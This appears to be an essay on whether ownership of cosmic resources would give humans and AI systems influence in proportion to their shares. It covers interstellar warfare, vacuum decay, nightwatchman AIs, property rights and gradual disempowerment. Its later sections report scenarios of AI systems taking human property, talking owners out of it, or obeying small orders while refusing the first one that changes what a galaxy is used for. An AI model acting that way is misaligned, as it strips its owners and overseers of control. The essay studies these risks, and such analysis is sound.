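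Beams spread, so keeping one as narrow as the Earth takes a very large mirror. Light of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D spreads to a width of about λL/D over a distance L. At a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, the mirror would have to be nearly two million kilometres wide, which is wider than the Sun. A civilisation that had surrounded its stars with solar collectors could probably build one, but smaller mirrors might be enough. Mirrors 1,000 kilometres wide would produce beams 24 million kilometres across at the target. The Earth would catch about three ten-millionths of the light, which would still break it apart in about two hours.

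The attacker's bigger problem is that its information is old. It sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a space habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second, a modest manoeuvre even for today's spacecraft, could be up to 17 light-years from where the attacker expected it. A beam wide enough to cover everywhere the habitat might be would deliver about 1.3 watts per square metre, about a thousandth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth.

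Millidge therefore expects a careful civilisation to draw the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats on irregular paths. Each would carry enough fuel for billions of years. He says attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

Collectors around a star gather energy efficiently but can't dodge an attack. Compact minds think fastest but are also good targets, so a civilisation that expects war may have to spread its minds out and accept slower thought.

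### Projectiles and fleets

A projectile can carry sensors and correct its aim as it approaches, but it is slower than light, so the defender may see it coming. If it travels a distance L at speed v, the light from its launch arrives L/v − L/c before it does. Over 2.5 million light-years, a projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light gives about 280,000 years of warning. An attacker can shorten the warning to 25,000 years by launching at 99%, which takes 4.7 times as much energy as 90%, or to 2,500 years by launching at 99.9%, which takes more than 16 times as much.

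A defender can make a projectile miss by pushing it sideways, without destroying it. A laser can supply the push by boiling material off one side. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's physics, objects that this takes a lot of energy. It estimates that about 10²⁰ joules are needed to make a million-tonne projectile, starting one light-hour away, miss a target 100 kilometres wide. But the attacker has to supply about 10²⁶ joules to get that projectile to 90% of the speed of light. Even if the critique is right, the defender uses about a millionth of the energy the attacker does.

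The harder part is noticing the projectile in time. A projectile first spotted one light-hour away arrives seven minutes after the light that revealed it, while one spotted 1,000 light-years away leaves the defender 110 years to respond. Attackers can make projectiles cold and dark and send them in huge numbers, but defenders can post telescopes far outside their galaxy and spread dust along the likely approaches, where anything moving that fast would light up. The defender seems to have the advantage on energy, but it is much less clear whether defenders could find projectiles better than attackers could hide them.

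An invasion fleet also has to stop. A ship arriving at 90% of the speed of light would need 3.4 tonnes of fuel for every tonne it delivered, even with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into a beam of light. If its exhaust left at a tenth of the speed of light, it would need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel per tonne delivered. The braking engine would point at the defenders and burn for thousands of years, so they would almost certainly see it. A ship could instead use a magnetic field to brake against the thin gas between the stars, but that also gives off radiation. Any ships that survived would then have to fight a civilisation with all its industry nearby. Millidge thinks an attacker might succeed late in a war if a few self-replicating machines slipped through and multiplied inside the galaxy.

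### Larger attackers and closer ones

Wiblin expects each galaxy to remain with whoever settled it first, because an attacker would use up more resources than it could win. The proportionality view would then hardly depend on premise 3, since nobody would contest anything. Each party would decide what happens in its own galaxies, so its share of the future would be its share of galaxies.

Millidge's two civilisations are about the same size, though, so the critique calls his result circular. Suppose that overcoming one unit of defence takes k units of attack, and that a holder puts a fraction f of its resources into defence. An attacker then uses up kf units of resources for every unit it captures, so it loses resources whenever f is more than 1/k. If k is 100, a holder that puts just over 1% of its resources into defence is safe from an attacker of any size that seeks a net gain.

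A small holder isn't safe from an attacker that is willing to lose resources. If the AI in Christiano's example put all of its 1% share into defence, humans with the other 99% could still overwhelm it unless attacking took more than 99 times the resources of defending. Wiblin gives the example of an attacker that hates the other civilisation for ideological reasons, though he thinks it could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating. Scattering helps a small defender because Lanchester's linear law then applies instead of the square law, so the attacker's larger numbers give it less of an advantage.

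Distance provides much of a defender's protection. A projectile from the star nearest the Sun, flying at 90% of the speed of light, gives less than six months' warning. A laser attack from there would rely on light that takes about eight years to travel from the target to the attacker and back. In that time, a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second could move less than twice the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position. One star's entire output, spread over the whole region where the habitat might be, would be slightly stronger than sunlight on Earth. The output of ten stars would heat everything there to about 250 °C. An attacker with ten times the resources can therefore overcome this kind of evasion from a neighbouring star, but not from another galaxy.

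Humans and their AI systems are far closer together than galaxies are. Easy defence might preserve a division of the galaxies, but it wouldn't protect people on Earth while the division was still being decided.

Unknown physics could also invalidate the argument. If wormholes exist, an attacker that got one end of a wormhole into the defender's galaxy could send reinforcements through it, though the defender could use wormholes too. Millidge considers only physical attacks, but a rival that can persuade or hack the minds in a galaxy doesn't need to conquer it.

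### Planets and first strikes

Branwen argues in *Colder Wars* that war between planets strongly favours whoever strikes first. He says a surprise nuclear attack was tempting early in the Cold War because it could come from many places at once, destroy a country, get past any defence, and leave no time to respond. He thinks these advantages would be even greater in space. An attacker could secretly travel to the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune with about 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres wide. It could blacken one of these objects with soot to hide it from telescopes and send it towards the inner planets.

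He doubts that fear of retaliation would prevent such an attack. After a nuclear explosion, investigators can trace the material to the country that made it. But they couldn't tell who pushed an asteroid from the victim's own Kuiper Belt, and an attacker could steal one from a third star system to frame its inhabitants.

Branwen adds that blowing up the asteroid wouldn't help because the same mass would still be coming, but this is true only if the defenders act late. If the pieces drift apart at 10 metres per second for a year, they spread over a disc about 50 times as wide as the Earth, and about one in 2,500 would hit the Earth.

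Branwen says defenders can bury their weapons hundreds of metres underground, cool them with the oceans and see attackers from far away. But attackers can put lasers on an asteroid too, and those lasers only have to last until impact. He thinks it is unclear who has the advantage, and he isn't optimistic.

Wiblin and Millidge disagree less than it seems, since both think that anything on a predictable path is in serious trouble. The Earth is on such a path and can't move out of the way. Wiblin is somewhat reassured that nobody has destroyed it in the past billion years, which suggests that no hostile mature civilisation lives nearby. He thinks people could put backups of civilisation on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. Until they do, premise 4 doesn't apply to humanity.

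### A weapon that leaves nothing to own

If a galaxy takes few resources to defend, its holder can protect it from someone who wants to own it. The same defence might be useless against someone willing to destroy everything, if physics allows a weapon that can. Vacuum decay is the candidate physicists have studied most.

Empty space is an arrangement of nature's fields that has less energy than any similar arrangement, but a very different one might have even less. If so, our vacuum is only *metastable*, like a ball resting in a dip partway down a hill. Forcing a tiny region into the lower-energy state could start a bubble that grew and converted everything around it.

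Small bubbles collapse. In a simple model, a bubble of radius R has energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε,

where σ is the energy cost of each unit of surface and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases. If R is less than 2σ/ε, the bubble lowers its energy by shrinking, and if R is greater, by growing. A growing bubble soon expands at nearly the speed of light. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside, so nobody would survive, and people outside would get almost no warning.

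Whether our vacuum is metastable depends heavily on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is stable only if that mass is below about 171.5 GeV. The standard average is within about one standard deviation of this limit, while another estimate is 2.6 standard deviations above it. The calculation also assumes that the Standard Model, today's theory of particles, still holds at energies far beyond any experiment. Even a metastable vacuum would on average last much longer than the current age of the universe, so the worry is that someone could trigger its decay.

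*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of 20 physicists. *Vacuum Decay*, a post on the same survey, gives their average estimates as a 46% chance that the vacuum is metastable and, if it is, a 19% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay. Few of them answered close to 19%, since 11 said 0% and five said 90% or more. Four of the 11 argued that if decay could be triggered, it would already have happened naturally, in the hot early universe or later. The five reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics allows.

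Natural events are a poor test of whether someone could trigger vacuum decay. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) calculates that it would take about 1,000 Higgs particles acting together. Cosmic rays sometimes collide at enormous energies, but never in large numbers at once, so they haven't tested whether this would work. The heat of the early universe isn't a good test either, since heat alone would trigger decay only extremely rarely.

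In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder puts the chance that our vacuum is metastable at about 90% and the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay at about 25%. The 25% combines a 10% chance of doing it through the Higgs field with a 16% chance of doing it through quantum gravity. The 16% is a guess, because nobody understands quantum gravity well enough to give a firmer estimate.

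### How much a party would have to own

A destructive weapon is a problem for the proportionality view if parties with few resources can build it. The Higgs method needs very little energy. Binder calculates that the starting bubble would contain less than a kilojoule. But it needs extreme precision, because the particles would have to converge as a single spherical wave on a region far smaller than a proton. Just producing the particle beams would take an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Such an accelerator would fit easily around one star, but Binder can't see how anyone would then get the Higgs particles into the right state.

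Some physicists have suggested using tiny black holes to start the bubble. With existing methods, making one by colliding two particles would take an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Stronger electric fields could shorten the accelerator, but collisions would still be very rare even if it used all the light of a galaxy.

Recent calculations also make it look less likely that black holes would trigger vacuum decay. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026) finds, in simplified models, that bubbles around small black holes slow down because they radiate away energy. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026) concludes that black holes most likely aren't enough to trigger decay in the Higgs field.

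If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies has 100 billion stars, the owner of one star has one part in 2 × 10²¹ of the total. If the Higgs method works, that owner could destroy everyone else's resources. If only the black hole method works, it might take the owner of a whole galaxy, who still has only one part in 20 billion. In either case, someone with a tiny share could destroy far more than they owned, but they could use that power to build the future they wanted only by threatening people who had more to lose.

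### One actor among billions

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling many star systems makes such a disaster nearly certain if it is possible at all. Spreading out protects a civilisation from asteroids and wars, but it also creates more people who could destroy everything, and only one has to do it. If each of n independent systems has a probability p of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one does is

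1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a hundred billion systems, even a p of one in a trillion would mean about one such disaster every thousand years. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

Stone lists several dangers of this kind and gives rough guesses for each. The table includes strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

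| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |

Stone also assumes that the list covers less than half of the real dangers. The estimate for vacuum decay is twice Binder's estimate of the chance that anyone could trigger it. If Millidge is right about defence, 75% is probably too high for self-replicating machines, because a galaxy's inhabitants could watch their territory and destroy the machines while there were still few.

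The formula also assumes that the star systems act independently. If the same AI ran every colony, or if all civilisations agreed that destroying the universe was wrong, a hundred billion systems might behave more like a handful. But the agreement would have to be very reliable, since a single exception is enough to destroy the universe. The argument seems correct about vacuum decay if someone with one star can trigger it, which is the least certain part.

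Some settlers might escape. A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* points out that probes moving away at close to the speed of light could stay ahead of a disaster that spreads at that speed, until the expansion of space separates them from it for good. Binder's model gives the condition. If τ is the time between settling a galaxy and triggering decay there, the frontier stays ahead when

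v/c > e^(−τ/T),

where v is the speed of the probes and T is roughly 14 to 17 billion years, the timescale on which space expands. Probes that keep up 99% of the speed of light escape if nobody triggers decay within about 150 million years of settlement. If someone does it after a million years, the probes need more than 99.99%. Most of the galaxies behind the frontier could be lost either way.

### An enforcer on every probe

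Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to prevent this. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the name "nightwatchman state" for a government that does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts. In Forethought's version, every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few rules wherever the probe settles. The rules would forbid seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

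Forethought argues that punishing offenders can't work. Other galaxies might not hear about a conquest for millions of years, and each would rather leave the response to someone else. Vacuum decay would leave nobody to punish the civilisation that started it. Forethought adds in a footnote that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, but messages between stars take years.

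The nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage in its colony by monitoring the growth of heavy industry and the creation of other superintelligent systems. It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman, and it could limit racing so that settlers didn't burn whole stars to get ahead. It could also make long-distance trade possible. If someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda each promised to use resources as the other wished, neither could easily check for cheating, but the nightwatchmen at both ends could.

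A nightwatchman would have to be in place early. One that left after the first probes might never catch up, or might find that the colonists had become too strong to control. It would also have to be so reliable that, by Forethought's standard, the expected number of failures over all civilisations and the whole future is far below one. In a galaxy with a hundred billion settled systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in a hundred billion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could achieve this, but nobody has built anything close to it.

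Forethought raises several objections to its own idea:

- The rules might be bad and hard to change, which would block moral progress. If they were easy to change, someone could weaken them for their own purposes.
- Identical nightwatchmen might all have the same bug, and each would control its colony. Different designs would avoid this, but more designs would mean a greater chance that at least one was faulty.
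- Extensive surveillance would reduce the value of the future for people who care about privacy and self-government. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted out of reach of one another, since a disaster in one could no longer spread. But then nobody would be there to prevent astronomical suffering.
- People might not be able to guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules. In that case Forethought would probably oppose the whole proposal.

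*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets out a similar idea and notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking along the same lines in 2022. A reader of the forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested increasing people's resources tenfold at a time and watching what goes wrong, to gain experience before anyone leaves the solar system. On Ord's figures, humanity's present power supply would have to grow tenfold about 13 times to match the Sun's whole output.

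Nightwatchmen would make premise 4 true by forcibly preventing anyone from taking what others held. But they would also break the link between resources and power. A nightwatchman might use a tiny part of its colony's energy and still overrule everyone there, because it arrived first and kept anyone from building a rival. The owner of a thousand galaxies would have to obey the same rules as the owner of one star. Much of the power over the long-run future would belong to whoever wrote the rules and whoever could change them. Forethought suggests that everyone might vote on new prohibitions, but leaves open who would count as a voter and how the voting would work.

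## Whether the gap between humans and AIs follows resource shares

AI systems might far outnumber humans in any such vote, so humans would probably need resources of their own as well. How much those resources would help depends on whether people keep their present brains, move their minds onto faster hardware, or stay as they are and have AI systems act for them.

Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Most people now work at least partly for their own benefit, so one person often fills all three roles. Once machines do the work, humans could still decide what it is for.

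### People who keep the brains they have

Extra energy can't make one person with an ordinary brain think faster. It helps a group a little more, because it can feed more people. Suppose, for illustration, that a mature AI could do one person's work on one watt. A person needs about 100 watts in food alone, so humans could do just under half of all the work if they had 99% of the energy, and about 0.01% of it if they had 1%.

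Premise 1, equal designs, fails for these people. Extra resources raise their share of the work, but the hundredfold handicap never shrinks.

Carlsmith says that biological humans won't be able to compete as workers once technology nears its limits. Some people reply that everyone will always want human priests and poets, but he points out that this assumes humans will still have the power to pay for them. Keeping human labour important would require severe limits on competition, which he doesn't think is the right path in the long run.

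### People who move to faster hardware

Someone whose mind ran on a computer could use extra resources to think faster or run more copies of themselves, which would narrow the gap. How far it narrowed would depend on how good the new design was.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, asked why, if engineers can keep upgrading AIs so that they never become obsolete, they couldn't do the same for humans. The host, Daniel Filan, answered that AIs are easier to work on. Developers can record everything an AI learned from and look at each of its artificial neurons, and they could design it from the start to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains didn't evolve to be upgraded.

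Assadi replied that a digital copy of a human brain would have most of the same advantages. Filan counts such a copy as human, but he thinks copying a brain would also copy its awkward structure. He called his argument speculative, partly because developers have so far improved AIs by making them bigger and harder to understand.

If Filan is right, premise 2 would hold for people on faster hardware, since their thinking would grow with their energy, but premise 1 would still be false. The owner of a copied brain that used a hundred times as much energy as the best design would be no better placed than the biological workers with 99% of the energy. The owner could remove the handicap by replacing the inefficient parts. Someone who replaced them all would match any AI with the same resources, but might have little in common with the original person except some memories and values.

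Not everyone would mind such a gap. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov uses "the future of humanity" for all the minds and developments that grow out of our civilisation, and he expects many of those minds will never have been human. He excludes alien AIs unless humanity's descendants, on reflection, come to see them as a good part of that future.

### People who have AI systems work for them

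A person with an ordinary brain could own AI systems of the best possible design, just as parents can rely on a guard much stronger than they are to protect their children. Premises 1 and 2 would then be true of the AI systems' labour, whatever the owner's own abilities. If premises 3 and 4 also held, extra resources would narrow the gap in influence proportionally, but they wouldn't narrow the gap between the owner's own thinking and an AI's.

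Carlsmith describes a common picture in which everyone has an AI assistant that goes out to earn money and fight wars, then returns with resources that the owner spends on whatever the owner thinks is good. He finds this picture strange and, in many ways, problematic. It assumes that someone can take the values out of a person's head and put those values in charge of a much more capable machine.

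That assumption isn't one of the four premises, but this case depends on it more than on any of them. People also have little time to check what their machines do. Shulman thinks a small part of the Earth's sunlight could power 50,000 artificial minds per person. Someone who owned that many and spent all 16 waking hours supervising them could give each a little over one second of attention a day. Owners could appoint some of the minds to supervise the others, but they would then have to trust the supervisors.

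### A comfortable sliver

Nesov thinks that if AI development continues on its present course, humans will probably survive but AI systems will take nearly everything. Keeping humans alive would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so he expects it to do so if it cares about them even slightly. He compares this to finding a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people wouldn't want to let die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk.

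He doesn't expect AI systems to treat humans the way factory farms treat animals. Farms keep animals to get something out of them, and the suffering is a side effect. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing from a process that hurt them. It could also help humans live as well as physics allows on whatever share of resources they received.

But it couldn't get more computation out of the same matter. Nesov argues that humanity's descendants could therefore never grow to the level of the strongest AIs. After the stars have burned out, their smaller stores of resources would also limit how many of them could live and for how long.

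Suppose humanity holds a billionth of all resources and AI systems hold the rest. Nesov puts the reachable universe at about 4 billion galaxies, so humanity would have four. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, each person alive today could have 50 stars. The table assumes that both sides use equally good designs, so humans must either have changed their own hardware or have AI systems that work faithfully for them.

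| What the two sides are doing | How humans compare with the AIs |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks | The AIs complete a billion times as many |
| Multiplying matrices | The AIs' matrices are 1,000 times as wide |
| Guessing keys | The AIs can search keys 30 bits longer |
| Chaotic forecasting (at best) | The AIs' forecasts last 21 error-growth times longer |
| A contest with exponent 0.55, as in Connect Four | Humans win about once in 90,000 |
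| A contest with exponent 1 | Humans win once in a billion |
| A contest with exponent 2 | Humans win once in a billion billion |

The gap in total computation is as wide as the difference in resources, but the gap on single hard problems can be quite small. Humans could keep their messages secret from the AIs by adding 30 bits to each key, and they could verify the AIs' solutions to problems whose answers are easy to check. Humans might understand the universe nearly as well as the AIs do and still have almost no chance of winning anything that the AIs also wanted.

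Whether such a share would limit the growth of individual minds, as Nesov thinks, depends on its absolute size. Because of signal delays, a fast mind has to fit around one star, so a person with 50 stars could build a mind as large as any AI's, unless the AIs spent a very long time packing many stars together. Humans would just have far fewer such minds.

The limit would be much tighter if humanity got only a billionth of the solar system. Its share of the Sun's output would be 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, a little over twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Each person alive could have 48 million watts, enough to run about 2.4 million minds that each use as much power as a human brain. An AI that used the rest of the Sun's output would have a billion times as much power as all of humanity.

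A finite store of energy limits how long either humans or AIs can keep thinking. If humans had a billionth as much energy as the AIs but did as much thinking each year, their energy would run out after a thousand years, while the AIs' would last a trillion. To last as long as the AIs, humans would have to do a billionth as much thinking each year.

Nesov concludes that most arguments about how fast to build advanced AI use the wrong timescale. If humanity waited 1,000 years and then built a superintelligence that served it, humanity could still have nearly everything within its reach. On Ord's figures, it would lose about one reachable galaxy in 5 million by waiting. Some people reply that humanity might destroy itself in other ways before then. Nesov answers that a humanity able to enforce such a long pause could probably prevent those disasters too.

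His argument is strongest for someone who cares about the distant future at least as much as about people alive now, nearly all of whom would die during the wait. He suggests they could have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived later. A commenter doubted that someone revived this way would be the same person, and that anyone would keep the bodies frozen through a period of upheaval.

Other commenters doubted that humans would get even a sliver. One repeated an analogy from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, the same share as two dollars out of $4 billion. Billionaires could easily spare two dollars, but they don't give it to everyone who wants it. Nesov replied that billionaires face far more requests than they could meet, whereas there is only one humanity to preserve. Another commenter thought the outcome was fragile,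 because humans would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if the AIs valued them slightly more.

The reply about billionaires seems fair, but it implies that the humans' holdings would do little to protect them. Easy defence in space wouldn't help humans hold the Earth, because the Earth can't move out of the way of an attack. As long as humans had only the Earth and a little sunlight, they would keep both because the AIs allowed it.

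### Who would honour a claim to a galaxy

Humans might keep far more than a tiny share if AI systems respected the property that people already own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel work out who would then be rich. They argue that until now, saving by the rich has partly corrected the inequality it causes. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as machines accumulate, each one earns its owner less and wages rise.

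When machines can do all the work, an extra machine no longer needs an extra worker to be useful. Capital owners' share of income, historically 20% to 40% in developed countries, would then approach 100%. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those among the richest at that point who saved the most and invested for the highest long-run returns. The richest 1% of American households already hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. When Patel shared the essay, he predicted that descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies.

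Owners of land and other natural resources now receive about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel also expect this share to rise to 100% as civilisation approaches technological maturity and fills the world with solar panels and robot factories, which fits premise 2 well. If anyone can build the best machines, only the matter and energy that go into them are scarce. Shares in a company whose value lay in its secret software might be worthless by then. An investor who wanted galaxies would have to exchange those shares for territory, or for the means of reaching it, while other people still wanted the shares.

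All of this assumes that human property rights survive. Simon Lermen, a writer on LessWrong, thinks they almost certainly won't. In *On Owning Galaxies*, he argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A chief executive with an AI loyal only to him wouldn't resign just because the board had the legal right to remove him, and Lermen sees no reason why an AI that served nobody would respect legal rights any more than he would.

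He adds that even an AI that followed the law could talk people into signing their property away. Several AIs might lose less by respecting one another's claims than by fighting, but they wouldn't have to include humans in the arrangement. An AI that cared about people might not preserve their claims either, since it would have no reason to favour whoever owned shares when it took over.

Ben Thompson is also sceptical in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to imagine that AI with fantastic abilities would still obey human owners under the property laws of 2025.

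In the discussion of Lermen's post, the writer Scott Alexander argues that the survival of property is one of several possibilities. He agrees that nobody gets anything if the AI's goals conflict with ours. But companies now train their models to follow a published document about how to behave, and he thinks a superintelligence might follow a later version of it. That version probably wouldn't tell the AI to obey one person in a coup, because the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government would all object. In this scenario, policymakers would get good advice from their AI systems, and money would survive because the people in charge were used to it and nobody had time to replace it.

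A commenter accepted that a chief executive acting alone would find it hard to redirect the AI, but thought a whole company might do so at everyone else's expense. Another said that whoever controlled the AI would need to buy off only a few people, not all the world's property owners.

Even if Alexander is right, he has described a world in which a small group controls the AI and chooses to honour everyone's shares. A person with shares worth a galaxy would keep the galaxy only as long as the group, or the AI it controlled, wanted to honour the claim. The group would therefore hold the resources in the sense that matters to the proportionality view.

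### When a stronger AI would leave human property alone

An AI strong enough to take everything might still find it more profitable not to. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) models an AI that cares nothing for humans but wants zinc that they own. If humans can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but humans can move some production to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of the zinc so that the humans will stay.

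In a worse case the humans can't leave. The AI could still be better off with a regular tax, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it can take in each later year, and T what a tax would bring in every year. Let δ be the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The tax is worth T/(1 − δ) in total and theft is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI prefers the tax when

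δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, s is 20 and T is 40, the AI taxes humans as long as it values next year's gains at 75% or more of this year's. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it doesn't age.

He also considers an AI that has only one chance to steal. Humans could then produce just enough to live on, and the AI would have to pay in advance for anything more. He concludes that the worst outcome is possible only if humans can't punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

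This depends on humans being useful. If the AI can mine the zinc itself after taking the mines, and gets more from them than the tax would have brought in, then s is larger than T, S − s is smaller than S − T, and the condition fails however patient the AI is. Patience would make theft more attractive, because a patient AI would give more weight to the later income from the mines.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI busy with interstellar engineering might therefore leave zinc mining to humans. But a mature AI that wanted more miners could run more copies of itself, and the humans would be using land and energy that could support those copies. It would gain by employing humans only if they needed fewer resources than machines to do the same work, and they almost certainly wouldn't.

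The same problem affects the argument of Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher. They argue that, by default, humans and AIs each do best by disabling or destroying the other, although the conflict would greatly harm both. They think trade would become the better choice if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue. Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that their argument assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

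Assadi's own argument doesn't depend on this. Alaska has about $1 trillion of property that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone would then worry about whose property was next. When the Bolsheviks seized nearly all Russian land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though there was also a civil war. If AIs owned property too, they would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even if humans did no work and lived on rent.

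He accepts that this could fail. A single AI that dominated everything wouldn't need anyone's trust. Several AIs might coordinate so well that they could take human property without making one another nervous, or they might agree on a rule that only AIs can own things. He thinks such outcomes are less likely if AIs enter the economy gradually than if they meet human society suddenly, as British settlers met the Tasmanians, whom they nearly wiped out.

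Filan asked why the AIs wouldn't just draw the line between those who do useful work and those who don't. Assadi answered that every AI can expect a better one to replace it some day, so none of them wants a rule that lets others take the property of the obsolete. Filan replied that there must eventually be a best possible AI, which would have nothing to fear from such a rule. His objection therefore matters more the closer technology gets to its limits.

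Assadi had two answers. Tastes might keep changing, so the best AI for one fashion would be the wrong one for the next. The best AIs might also depend on weaker ones, which would refuse to work for the same wages if they saw humans lose everything. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to blow up the computers first.

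Filan's objection seems right about obsolescence. If so, premise 1 removes one of the better reasons for AIs to respect human property. Unequal shares could still give some AIs a reason to worry. An AI with a millionth of all resources would be nearly as defenceless against the largest holders as humans with a billionth, so it should oppose a rule that lets the strong take from the weak. It would have less reason to oppose a rule that lets AIs take from humans, if it trusted the other AIs to stop there.

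### Owners who stop deciding

Humans could also lose influence without anyone breaking a law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need human workers, consumers and taxpayers. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes. If AI systems did the work and generated the tax revenue, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

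AIs could gain control of resources without any of them seeking power. A company that let AI systems choose its suppliers and investments would do better than one whose managers had to approve everything, so cautious companies would shrink or do the same. The successful companies would spend some of their profits persuading governments to let AI systems make more of these decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, and perhaps grow richer, and measured economic growth is strong, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions and direct more and more activity towards ends unrelated to humans. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

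Relative disempowerment can happen even if humans remain the legal owners of all property and shares. The proportionality view can account for this, since on that view only what people control matters. But Kulveit and colleagues think people have influence largely because others need their work and cooperation. If the proportionality view is right, people who truly controlled matter and energy at maturity wouldn't need to be useful to anyone.

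In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit made the stronger prediction that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. He argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that investors who can't see inside private companies can't just buy a share of everything. AI systems would know much more about which assets were worth owning. Trammell and Patel's figures give this some support, since private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently.

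Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power after their work loses its value, because power can also come from the ability to destroy things. Democracy might survive if that ability were widely spread, for instance if many people could engineer a dangerous virus. Kulveit replied that a virus threatens humans much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. Vacuum decay would threaten machines too, if anyone could trigger it. A state might also try to reduce the danger from a large population with such weapons, perhaps by keeping fewer people in places that were easier to guard.

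Owners could find it hard to tell whether they still had control. A family whose AI managers ran a galaxy could find out only by giving an order that the managers would rather not follow. The managers might obey small orders for millions of years because obeying required almost no sacrifice, then refuse the first order that would change what the galaxy was used for.

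## Proposals for dividing the resources of space

Nobody owns any galaxies yet, so people can still choose how to divide them. If the four premises of the proportionality view are right, that choice will matter more than almost any law a government passes afterwards. Taxes can change who is rich on Earth within a generation, but an owner who can defend a galaxy with a small part of its resources can refuse to pay them.

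If the roughly 4 billion galaxies that Nesov counts as reachable were divided equally among the 8 billion people alive, each person would get half a galaxy, or 50 billion stars. With Ord's figure of 20 billion, each would get two and a half galaxies.

*If the stars were given out today* calculates what people would get if the stars were divided in proportion to present wealth, as estimated by the bank UBS. It assumes 20 billion galaxies, and the table scales its results down to 4 billion galaxies.

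| Net worth today | Share of people | Share of wealth | Galaxies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.006 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 0.15 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 1.2 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 16 |

The 26 people with more than $50 billion would get almost a million galaxies each, and the poorest group would get about 600 million stars each. Most people have less than about $56,000 and would get less than under an equal division. If settlers never got beyond the Milky Way, an equal division would give everyone about 12 stars each, and the poorest group would have one star for every six people.

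### First come, first served

If governments agree on nothing, whoever reaches an empty galaxy first will probably keep it. This rule would work without a court or a list of owners. The resources each party has now would matter little, since an AI with 1% of the Sun's output might claim every galaxy within reach by starting a month early. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggested that a country might get a head start if it already had mines and factories in space, or if it built there slowly and secretly until it was too far ahead to stop. The rule gives every party a reason to launch before anyone has decided how to use the galaxies.

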